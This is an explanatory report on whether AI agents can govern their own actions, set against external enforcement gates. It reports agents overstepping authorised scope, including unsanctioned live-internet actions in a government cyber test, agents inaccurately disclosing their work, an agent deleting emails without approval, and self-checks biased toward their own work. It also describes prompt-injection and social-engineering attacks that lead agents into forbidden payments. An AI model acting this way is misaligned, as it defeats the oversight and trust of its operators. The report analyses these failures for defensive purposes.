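# Can an AI agent be trusted to govern its own actions? Self-governance compared with external enforcement

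## What it means for an agent to govern its own actions

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by repeatedly choosing and carrying out actions through tools, which are ordinary programs such as a database, an email account or a payment system. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit files, prepare reports and send money. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for what it does. Every operator needs a way to decide which of the agent's actions may go ahead. Under self-governance, the agent itself decides whether its next action complies with the rules. The alternative is an external gate, a component that the agent cannot alter and that allows or refuses each action before it takes effect.

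### The agent loop and the refund rule

A language model on its own only produces text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (roughly, word fragments) to probabilities for the next token, with no memory between uses and no effect on anything outside it. Researchers changed this with systems such as ReAct and Toolformer, which mixed the model's reasoning with calls to tools. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to give it. The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

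*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses the term "execution path" for the sequence of steps an agent takes, and reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. The model chooses each step as it goes, so the same agent may take different paths on the same task. An operator therefore cannot review the agent's behaviour in advance, as an engineer could with a fixed workflow.

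In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software company meshIQ, describes a simple business rule in which refunds below $100 go through automatically and those above $100 wait for a person to confirm them. Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a $250 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and proposes a $250 refund. Under the rule, the refund must wait until a member of staff approves it.

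Getting from the rule to that result takes three jobs. First, someone has to write the policy, the rules about which actions an agent may take and under what conditions. Basu's wording doesn't cover a refund of exactly $100, so the shop has to settle that (here, the agent may pay it alone), as well as whether three $90 refunds to one customer count as one. Second, something has to decide whether a particular refund complies. Under the simple rule, it allows the refund if the amount is at most $100 or a person has confirmed it, and otherwise holds it. Third, something has to enforce the decision, so that a held refund is not paid.

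These jobs can easily be separated. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) stresses that an enforcement mechanism takes its policy as given, so a gate would enforce a $10,000 limit even if someone had typed that figure by mistake. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) also distinguishes a written rule from its effect, stating that "specification is not enforcement". Even advocates of self-governance mostly leave people to write the policy, so the dispute is about who should decide and enforce.

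### Six places to put the same rule

The shop can place its refund rule anywhere from the inside of the model to the computers of another company.

Training is the innermost place to put a rule. The developer adjusts the model's numerical weights until it tends to behave in certain ways. A developer with thousands of business customers is unlikely to train in one shop's refund limit, so training would more plausibly teach the model to generally follow the operator's instructions and ask a person before taking a costly step. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) note in *Think Before You Act* that such compliance is probabilistic, since the same model can behave differently in different contexts.

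The shop can also write the rule into the prompt, the text that the model receives at the start of each task. Kaptein and colleagues grant that an instruction to get confirmation for refunds above $100 makes a violation less likely. If the model proposes the $250 refund anyway, the instruction does not block it.

Bandara and colleagues propose a self-check called a "pre-action governance reasoning loop". Before every consequential action, the agent consults a written rule set and then proceeds, corrects its plan or passes the case to a person. The rules come in four layers: global, workflow-specific, agent-specific and situational. The $250 refund should go to a person, but the same language model that proposed the refund judges whether it needs to.

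The fourth option is code in the agent's own process. The program that runs the loop can compare the amount with 100 before it contacts the payment system. This rule-based check gives the same answer for the same inputs, and the model's reading of the customer's message doesn't affect the comparison. But a monitor built into the program runs with the agent's authority. Kaptein and colleagues class such guardrails as "self-regulation" and point out that an agent able to write and run code could in principle bypass them.

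The shop can instead run the check as a separate service and give the payment credentials to that service alone. The agent submits its proposed refund, and the service pays small ones and holds the $250 one for confirmation. If the agent kept a copy of the credentials, it could pay the customer directly, and the check would be only advisory. Kaptein and colleagues call this voluntary compliance, where the agent can skip the check. In enforced compliance, every action must go through the check before it runs.

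The sixth place is a service run by another organisation, such as the shop's payment company. It could refuse any refund above $100 without confirmation from a named member of staff. The shop's engineers could then not remove the limit by editing the shop's systems.

### Three meanings of "external"

Across the six places, "external" has at least three meanings. A check can be outside the model, outside the agent's process (the running program, with its memory and permissions) or outside the operator's organisation.

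| Where the rule sits | What decides on the $250 refund | Outside the model? | Outside the process? | Outside the organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's learned habits | No | No | No |
| Prompt | The model, with the rule in its text | No | No | No |
| Self-check step | The model, in a further pass | No | No | No |
| Code in the agent's process | A rule-based check | Yes | No | No |
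| Operator's separate service | The operator's gate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another organisation's service | The other organisation's gate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Kairos* (2026), a design for an enforcement system, uses the word in the second sense. It puts the model, the tools, the memory and any processes the agent starts inside one isolated box, and places the monitor outside. Anything in the box can affect the outside world only through a small set of channels for files, network traffic and control, so the monitor does not have to determine whether a tool call or a script produced an effect. The design counts the connection to the model's provider as internal, even though the provider is usually another company.

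Bandara and colleagues distinguish self-governance from external enforcement differently. They describe runtime guardrails, after-the-fact audits and training as constraints imposed from outside, and offer deliberation inside the agent as the alternative. Yet training is built more deeply into the model than any other safeguard in the table, while their own rule set is given to the model as text each time. They seem to use "external" for rules that the agent does not reason about before it acts.

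BLOG@CACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* blurs the terms in a different way. Rahul Chandel, an engineer who worked on a messaging platform that sent two million notifications a second across 47 markets, recalls that each new algorithm set off weeks of legal and compliance review. He asks for governance that is "internal", but his examples include a layer of code that blocks the deployment of an algorithm until it passes cryptographic checks for each jurisdiction. Most security engineers would call that an external gate. A reader objected that he was handing governance to the thing being governed, and a reply defending the article said the aim was AI bound by its programming to follow human rules. Much of this disagreement disappears once "external" is defined. Chandel wants to take slow human review out of routine decisions, and a fast rule-based check outside the agent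 would satisfy him. The weeks of delay he describes are therefore evidence against review by committees and lawyers, but they don't show how long an automated gate takes.

### What computer security requires of a check

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the United States Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The danger was a malicious user with legitimate access who could run his own programs. The report's main idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. An outside authority sets the permissions, and the monitor applies them.

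Anderson attached three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, so nothing the support agent reads, writes or runs can change the $100 limit or switch off the check. It must always be invoked, so every route by which the shop's money can reach a customer has to pass through it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which is easy for a comparison between an amount and a limit but not possible for a language model with billions of parameters.

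The report compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, with these requirements and found that it failed all of them. Most of the system ran with a basic memory check suspended. With its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and testers had broken into it several times.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies the model to agents almost unchanged. A monitor checks each tool call before it runs, and the attacker may influence what the agent reads but cannot bypass the monitor or edit the policy. Li and colleagues apply the same three criteria to current products and conclude that rules written in a prompt meet none of them. They also compared agents with operating systems and found that, of 116 standard operating-system mechanisms, agents had a true equivalent for 11 and entirely lacked 65, most of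 them protections. They attribute this to agent developers treating the language model as a cooperative component, whereas operating systems are designed on the assumption that a running program may be hostile. Checks placed outside the language model can also fail. In tests on three coding agents, they found access checks attached to single tools, so an action refused by one tool could still be carried out through another, which violates the "always invoked" requirement.

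Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder published a list of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Two of them, economy of mechanism and complete mediation, overlap with Anderson's requirements. Each has a direct reading for the refund agent:

- Economy of mechanism: the check should be short enough for a reviewer to read line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: the agent may make only the payments on a list of permitted ones, so a kind of payment that nobody thought about, such as a gift card, waits.
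- Complete mediation: the check looks at every refund afresh, and if the shop lowers its limit at noon, a refund at one minute past meets the new limit.
- Open design: the arrangement still works when customers know the $100 limit and how the check operates.
- Separation of privilege: a large refund needs two keys, the agent's request and a confirmation that the agent has no means of producing.
- Least privilege: the agent's account can return money on existing orders and can do nothing else with the shop's funds.
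- Least common mechanism: the refund check shares as little machinery as possible with the checks on the shop's other agents, since a flaw in a shared part harms all of them.
- Psychological acceptability: the confirmation screen shows the amount, the order and the reason clearly enough that staff use it properly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer and Schroeder presented these principles as warnings about where a designer should look again, not as absolute rules. Their glossary includes a term for the confirmation step, "prescript", which means a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, allowing for human judgement about whether the access is needed.

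A footnote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* separates mechanisms that prevent accidents from mechanisms that withstand a deliberate attack. Mechanisms that prevent accidents are often essential, but they have "little value in providing protection" if a user can bypass them on purpose. An agent that governs itself through a prompt rule or a self-check might issue far fewer wrong refunds and still be protected only against accidents.

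### The charges against each arrangement

Critics of self-governance argue that when an agent fails, its checks fail too. If the model misreads the order as one for $25, its self-check may well start from the same misreading. Bandara and colleagues also acknowledge that the same compliance question can get different answers on different runs. An agent can also be manipulated through prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. A customer's message that gets the model to pay out can also convince it that the payment is allowed. Finally, anyone who replaces the model, edits the prompt or changes the code may also remove the safeguard, perhaps without noticing, and an agent that can rewrite its own tools may do the same.

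Critics of external gates first object that every check takes time. An agent's task may run to thousands of steps, and a person takes far longer to confirm an action than code takes to run a comparison. IAPP's *Governing AI that actually listens*, an article for privacy professionals, similarly argues that more outside supervision will not allow autonomy to scale, and that AI systems should instead learn to uphold the limits people set. If all of a company's agents must pass through one service, a fault there can also stop them all at once, halting refunds, emails and file edits. The gate must also be trusted. *Kairos*, for example, assumes that its monitor covers every channel to the outside world, that the model's provider does not collude with an attacker, and that the monitor and the computer it runs on work correctly. These are trust assumptions, conditions that the safeguard depends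 on but does not itself check.

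## How an agent checks itself, and the mistakes it makes

### The case for letting an agent reason about its rules

Supporters of self-governance argue that outside review is too slow and that written rules never cover every case. Chandel makes the argument about speed in BLOG@CACM, the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He writes that software flags a suspicious payment in milliseconds, but human approval then takes days. He wants systems that interpret and enforce changing policies without human intervention, adjust their controls as risks change, and correct violations before the harm spreads. He compares them with Kubernetes, a program that automatically restarts failed software.

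His proposal excludes decisions about criminal justice or medical coverage. He writes that the system's primary job in a complex case is to stop and call a human expert. This requires the system to recognise which cases are complex, but a system that misreads a case may also misjudge its difficulty.

Bandara and colleagues make the argument about missing rules, and they draw it from research on people. Rules backed only by surveillance and punishment tend to lose their hold when nobody is watching. A person who understands why a rule exists is more likely to keep it unobserved, and can extend it to situations that its author never considered. At the online shop with the $100 refund limit, such a person would see that a $250 gift card carries the same risk as a $250 refund, even if the policy mentions only refunds. Bandara and colleagues expect an agent that reasons about the purpose of its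 rules to do the same, whereas a rule engine applies only the conditions that someone wrote down. (A gate that permits only listed kinds of payment would also stop the gift card, but it would stop harmless new payments too.)

Bandara and colleagues base their account of deliberation on dual process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic responses and slow, deliberate ones. A language model that writes a tool call immediately after reading a request resembles the fast kind, so they make it pause and consult its rules first. They cite research on people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in self-control, who can recite a rule but still fail to follow it. They take this to mean that self-governance requires an active check before each action, not just knowledge of the rules.

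Those who make the comparison with people acknowledge that it has an important weakness. People absorb rules over years, while a rule pasted into a prompt is closer to an outside instruction than to a conviction. The research on people is therefore a reason to test the idea on agents, but it can't replace testing.

### The pre-action loop, step by step

Bandara and colleagues built their loop into Flowr, a system of four agents that forecast demand, order stock, deal with suppliers and replenish distribution centres for supermarket chains. Suppose the ordering agent wants to place a $45,000 order. Before each call to the language model, ordinary code asks a rule server which rules apply to this agent under current conditions. The code puts those rules, with a reason for each, at the top of the model's instructions and tells the model to work through four stages:

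1. Intent formation: the model names the action it intends to take, which here is submitting the order to a verified supplier.
2. Rule retrieval: it reviews the applicable rules from all four layers. A global rule forbids irreversible actions without human confirmation, and a rule for this workflow requires human approval for orders above $10,000.
3. Permissibility reasoning: it writes out in ordinary language whether the order complies with every rule. If two layers conflict, the more general one takes precedence.
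4. Compliance decision: it proceeds, corrects itself or escalates. To correct itself, it revises the plan and goes through the loop again. To escalate, it stops and sends a person the intended action, the rule that it would break and its reasoning.

The model should escalate when no revision could make the action compliant, when the action is irreversible, or when the model is unsure. Situational rules apply only during certain events. During a supplier disruption, for example, one such rule sends every change of supplier to a person, whatever the order is worth. The operator can also search a log of every pass through the loop.

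Bandara and colleagues also advise operators to write rules that are specific, say where possible what the agent should do, and give a reason. They expect a ban on sending user data outside the company to work better if it mentions privacy and the law. This advice, too, comes mainly from research on people, and they did not compare different wordings.

In this design, code selects the rules, inserts them and stores the log, but the language model alone makes the decision. If it wrongly writes "proceed", no other part of the loop stops the order. For applications that need the same answer every time, Bandara and colleagues recommend a rule-based enforcement layer as a second safeguard.

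### What forty test decisions can show

Bandara and colleagues tested the agent on four scenarios, running each one ten times with different phrasings of the input. The agent made the correct decision in 38 of the 40 runs.

| Scenario | Correct decision | Correct runs | Time added per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 seconds |
| Placing a $45,000 order | Escalate | 9 of 10 | 0.7 seconds |
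| Contacting a supplier missing from the registry | Self-correct | 9 of 10 | 0.9 seconds |
| Replacing a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 | 0.6 seconds |

The average delay of 0.65 seconds hardly matters in a supply chain, where a step takes seconds or minutes, but the errors matter more. Bandara and colleagues report an "escalation precision" of 100%, which means all 19 cases the agent passed to a person deserved a person's attention. Precision leaves out cases the agent should have passed on but didn't. The agent should have escalated in 20 runs but failed to in one, where the order was worth more than four times the limit.

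Two separate rules required human confirmation for that order. According to Bandara and colleagues, the agent retrieved the right rules and recognised the conflict, but then reasoned its way to a non-compliant conclusion. A line of code comparing 45,000 with 10,000 would have avoided this error.

Forty runs also leave a wide margin of uncertainty. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate based on 38 successes is about 83% to 99%. That range matters for an agent that takes many actions. An agent that is right 95% of the time has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of getting twenty independent decisions all right. The chance is 82% if it is right 99% of the time, and only 2% if it is right 83% of the time. Decisions within one task are unlikely to be independent, though. If errors cluster in awkward cases, more tasks will finish without any error, but a task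 that goes wrong may contain several.

The central claim of *Think Before You Act* is that governance inside the agent's reasoning produces more consistent and robust compliance than enforcement from outside. The test did not include an external gate. Its only baseline was an agent without governance, used to measure the delay governance added. The results therefore show that the loop usually worked in these four scenarios, but not that it worked better than an external gate.

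Bandara and colleagues describe an agent that considered contacting an unlisted supplier after a manipulated request, then switched to a verified one. They offer this as evidence that the agent generalised beyond its written rules. But their rule R4 already permits contact only with suppliers in the verified registry, so a simple lookup would have caught the problem. The agent also found an alternative supplier, which is useful but does not extend the rule to a new kind of case. A real test of generalisation would use a case that the rule's purpose covers but its wording misses, such as three $90 refunds to one customer at the shop under a policy that mentions only single refunds.

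### Mistakes that need no attacker

An agent can break a rule without anyone trying to deceive it. It may misapply a rule it has just read, as with the $45,000 order. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a larger scale, using 200 real incidents from a financial-sector organisation's security operations centre, the team that responds to cyberattacks. For each incident, a language model proposed a response plan drawn from five possible actions, which a human analyst would then review. Two of the actions, isolating a computer and restoring one, needed approval.

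Each model planned every incident twice. One prompt included the policy, with a line and a short reason for each rule, and the other left the policy out. Both prompts marked which actions needed approval. A rule-based check then counted the plans with at least one violation. Adding the policy lowered the share of plans with violations from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

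Barbieri and colleagues did not establish why. They mention differences in how providers handle instructions and in how the models plan as possible causes. Naming an action in a rule may also make a model more likely to propose it, but they did not test this. The result is evidence against assuming that a rule with a reason attached will at least do no harm. The operator would have to measure the effect for each model, and again after changing the model.

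The percentages reflect only approval violations, because the incidents never triggered the other rules. The check used only a list of actions, so it could not distinguish a plan to restore a computer immediately from a plan to restore it after someone had agreed. The human analysts had no violations in the same 200 incidents, partly because Barbieri and colleagues used mapping rules that counted the analysts' isolations as approved, without seeing approval logs. The contrast between the two prompts is more reliable, because both went through the same check. The check also removed all 466 unapproved actions from the plans, 431 of them restorations, without removing any step that the analysts had taken.

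A rule can also disappear from the text the model reads. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, described such a case on X in February 2026. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt* recounts it, though its author works for Kore.ai, which sells agent software to companies and so has an interest in the article's conclusion. Yue had tested an agent called OpenClaw on a small practice inbox for weeks without trouble. She then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent deleted and archived more than 200 emails. Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to run to her computer to end the program.

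TechRadar attributes the incident to context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long task grows too large, the surrounding program replaces older parts with a summary. The larger inbox triggered this step, and Yue's instruction was in the part the program summarized. When asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, the agent said yes. Compaction would explain the lost instruction, but not why the stop commands Yue sent during the deletions failed.

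The loop that Bandara and colleagues designed partly addresses this problem, because ordinary code reinserts the rules before every call to the model. An operator who relies on an instruction typed once into a conversation has no such protection. Weeks of success on a short task are also weak evidence that an agent will succeed at a long one, since the instructions that governed it in the practice inbox may no longer be in its context when it works in the real one.

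A model may follow precedent over a rule even when it can still apply the rule. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied small agents that handle private data on a user's device and decide whether to carry out each request from a larger agent in the cloud. One set of tests involved refunds above an approval limit. Suppose a manager has approved a $250 refund for one customer, and the small agent correctly pays it. A few requests later, the cloud agent asks for another large refund, this time without approval. The small agent should withhold it or ask the user, but the earlier payment makes it more likely to pay.

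To isolate this effect, Tian and colleagues built pairs of ten-item queues that differed only in the third item. The seventh item was always forbidden. The third was either an ordinary item or a look-alike, which had carried the same kind of restriction until someone with authority lifted it. They tested 13 models, all small enough to run on one graphics processor. In the most affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% with an ordinary item to 47.1% with a look-alike. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation in 192 runs to 45. The share of runs without a violation fell in all 13 models, but in two of them the drop was small enough to be chance. The published figures use the settings at which each model showed the largest effect.

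Editing the agents' histories helped locate the cause. When the researchers changed the record so that the agent had skipped the look-alike, it more often skipped the forbidden item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. In two models, a simple classifier could still distinguish the forbidden item from an ordinary one using the internal activations. The information was therefore available inside those models, but their decisions followed the earlier action.

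Asking for a one-word verdict before each action did not solve the problem, because most of the models the researchers queried wrote "ALLOWED" for the forbidden items that they then released. In their closing summaries, some models also attributed the look-alike's permission to the forbidden item. Every decision before the violation was correct, so an auditor would find no earlier wrong step.

A model that refuses a request may still grant it when asked again. When the cloud agent sent the same request ten times, each time in a new session, the most affected model released the forbidden item at least once in about three-quarters of the test cases.

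These models are much smaller than those behind most commercial agents, the prompts did not state the restriction outright, and the main tests switched off the models' extended reasoning. With reasoning on, four of the models still showed the pattern in a simulated telephone company. Tian and colleagues also fine-tuned twelve of the models on the decisions of the thirteenth, which barely showed the effect, and the share of safe runs rose to nearly 100% in all twelve. Training can therefore fix a specific weakness once someone has identified and measured it.

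### Why a self-check repeats the original error

An agent can catch such mistakes by checking its decisions, but the check is less useful the more often it fails in the same cases as the original decision. Suppose the shop's agent processes 1,000 refunds and gets 50 wrong, and its self-check misses one error in ten. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the original errors, the check catches 45 and lets 5 through.

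Now suppose 30 of the 50 errors come from an order record with a confusing layout, which the model misreads the same way each time. The self-check misses all 30, plus one in ten of the other 20, so 32 wrong refunds go through. The check now catches 36% of the errors instead of 90%. In general, if a share *s* of errors comes from a cause that also defeats the check, and the check misses a share *m* of the rest, the total share missed is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*. Here that is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64.

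Repeating the self-check helps little. If a second self-check missed errors independently of the first, it would reduce the 2 ordinary errors to 0.2 on average, but the 30 shared ones would remain. Even when only one error in ten is shared, the proportion of errors missed nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. These figures are invented, and an operator would have to measure the proportion of shared errors in a real agent.

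One source of shared error is a model's leniency towards its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same action at different points in a conversation. In the baseline, the user supplied the action in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model wrote the action itself and rated it either in the same response or in answer to a follow-up question. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on coding and tool use.

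In one set of tests, models fixed bugs in real software and then rated whether their fixes were correct, while automated tests showed which fixes worked. When models gave the ratings in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix was rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they were asked in a follow-up question, and to 89% when they rated the fix in the same response that produced it. Compared with the ratings from a new conversation, ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones.

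In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. The opposite shift, from a low rating to a high one, was five to ten times less common. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe code change when the conversation presented it as their own work.

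Khullar and colleagues found that merely telling the model it was the author had little effect, typically moving the average rating by no more than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the conversation contained the model's earlier output, and giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce it. They compare this bias to commitment in people, who tend to defend a course of action because they chose it. They also cite Tsui and colleagues (2025), who found that models corrected errors from outside sources but missed identical errors in their own output.

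This matters for the pre-action loop, in which the model names its intended action and then judges it in the same conversation. Bandara and colleagues did not test a version that moves the judgement to a separate conversation. An operator who evaluates a self-check on a fixed set of examples may also miss the problem. When another model had written the repairs, ratings in the same-response and follow-up formats were as accurate as in the baseline, at 0.99.

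A simple improvement is for the surrounding program to give the proposed action and the relevant facts to the same model in a new conversation. This was the baseline that scored 0.99 in the repair test, so sharing the conversation did more harm there than sharing the model. The check requires an extra call, in which the model has to read the material again. It also doesn't fix every shared error, because a model that misreads the confusing order record in one conversation may well misread it in another. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and the size of the bias over hundreds of steps is still unknown.

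### When agents go beyond their authorised scope

Leniency and misreading are errors of judgement. More capable agents have also taken unauthorised actions while persistently pursuing a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, declared a security incident after this happened in July 2026. It had asked agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, it catalogued a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including some directed at real people and organisations. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

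The technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and mentions no known harm. It is uncertain how far the main model recognised that its targets were real. The incident therefore doesn't establish whether the agents knowingly ignored a limit or mistook the real internet for part of the exercise, though the difference would have mattered little to the people targeted.

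Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that is not a failure rate for agents in general. The exercise covered seven models, yet Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The task called for attacking computer systems, which few business agents have any reason to do. AISI had also switched off the providers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The runs are most informative about how well an agent's own sense of its limits restrains it when an outer safeguard is missing.

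AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated setting. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

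In those runs the agent's self-check was correct, but the agent still acted. This resembles the errors in the Flowr test, where the agent noticed the conflict with its rules and then reasoned its way past it. Better judgement alone would not fix this, because the same model decides whether an action complies and whether to respect that decision. However, the OpenAI model was tested without the company's usual safeguards, and AISI noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected its behaviour.

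OpenAI had reached a more favourable view from its own evaluations, in which GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings can be true because the tests used different tasks, but an operator could not safely infer one result from the other. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

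OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on this point. The company had planned to release it in October but shelved it on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. It also fell short in telling users what work it had done, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

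Inaccurate reports are a particular problem for self-governance because the operator may have little other evidence. The traces in the pre-action loop, for example, are the model's own account of its reasoning. Preventing later changes to a log does not correct errors the model wrote into it. Separate records from the payment system or the email server would show what the agent actually did.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind the problem with scope. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up early, but it was also more inclined to continue without asking permission and to use outside tools, even when that could be unsafe. Jain said that balancing persistence and restraint remains difficult. For example, if training has made the shop's refund agent persistent, it can treat a refund awaiting approval as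 one more obstacle to solving the customer's problem.

OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions and use further training to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the model performs better on professional work and produces documents that follow the user's directions more closely, but gives no measurement of how well it stays within its authorised scope. OpenAI had also paused training its most capable models after other incidents, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That restriction works whether or not a model judges its own limits correctly.

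## What happens when someone manipulates the agent

The ordering agent's mistake over the $45,000 order was an accident, and how often such accidents happen depends on how often confusing cases arise. But someone who wants money from the shop's refund agent can search for confusing cases, then reuse or share any message that works. An agent's error rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when someone is trying to make it fail.

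### One channel for instructions and outside material

Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data. A payment program treats a customer's name as a name, whatever words it contains. But a language model receives both instructions and data as one stream of text. As Dongol explains in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the prompt holds the user's task together with the emails and web pages the agent reads, some of which an attacker may have written. The model has to infer which parts are instructions. An operator can mark outside material as untrusted, but the model has to interpret those marks too.

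Manipulation is a particular problem for self-checks. In the earlier refund calculation, the self-check caught about a third of the errors because only some of them had a cause that also defeated the check. An attacker looks for text that makes the refund seem both deserved and permitted, and the self-check misses every error that such text causes.

Manipulation takes two main forms. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the agent reads while working for someone else. In social engineering, the attacker talks to the agent directly and deceives or pressures it.

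### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission got the compiler to overwrite the file. Every permission check passed because the user was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write to the file.

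The refund agent is in a similar position. Customers cannot move the shop's money, but the agent can, and customers write much of the text it acts on. If a customer persuades the agent to pay $250, the payment system receives a valid request from an authorized account. The money goes out unless something also checks that a staff member has confirmed the payment.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates three questions that such a request combines: who is asking, what evidence supports the claim, and whether the action is permitted. Even if the customer gave her real name and her photograph proves that the coffee machine is broken, the agent is still not allowed to skip the confirmation.

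Boots tested whether an agent keeps these questions apart, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, in 1,260 runs of two fictional briefing tasks. In one comparison, the agent had agreed to give another agent limited help, and the other agent then asked for a step the user had not authorised. When the other agent cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead, the share of runs in which the agent made an unauthorised request rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. The agent still handled the evidence soundly, so a check on the facts alone would have missed the problem. Boots counted requests separately from completed actions because a permission check outside the agent can still block a request. The test used only one small model, which often overstepped even without the added pressure.

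### How well agents keep to a written policy under pressure

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models in a setting close to the refund example, a simulated shop with a database, 33 tools and a written policy. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a customer seeking something the policy explicitly prohibited. Only the assistant could read the policy. The customer had to adapt to the assistant's replies and keep trying after a refusal. In one scenario, the customer wanted a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. A matching legitimate task asked for a refund to a gift card already on the account. The researchers wrote 17 attack scenarios and varied the names, orders and amounts to produce 153 tasks.

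An assistant failed if it used a forbidden tool or if the database ended up in the wrong state. After running out of ways to persuade the assistant, the customer asked for any permitted alternative, and an assistant that did not provide it also failed. The failure rates are therefore an upper limit on the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant carries out a forbidden action.

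| Assistant | Customer with no prepared strategy | Customer with a prepared, adaptive strategy | Same, after an unrelated legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |
| Mean | 20% | 39% | 56% |

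Without an attack, the same assistants completed about 93% of the legitimate tasks, so trouble with the tools explains few of these failures. The ranking of the models is less certain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8 runs from 22% to 36%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the tasks are variations on only 17 scenarios.

The last column covers conversations in which the customer first completed an ordinary, unrelated task. That task gave the customer no new permission, yet the failure rate rose for every model. Conversation length alone does not seem to explain the rise. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two of the models with the original attack spread over a similar number of turns, the failure rate stayed near 40%, compared with 57% when the attack followed an unrelated task.

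They also sent two models the full policy again just before the attack. The failure rate was 51% with the reminder and 50% without it. Repeating the rules, as the pre-action loop does, protects an agent against losing them, but here the assistant still had the rule and the customer was persuading it to make an exception.

### When the agent holds someone's money

Personal agents that pay bills and answer messages face strangers as well as customers. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 30 applications, including payment, shopping, travel and work tools. It used 320 fraud scenarios, half in Chinese and half in English, written with advice from anti-fraud specialists. GPT-5.4 played the attacker and could only send messages. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised transfer or disclosed sensitive information.

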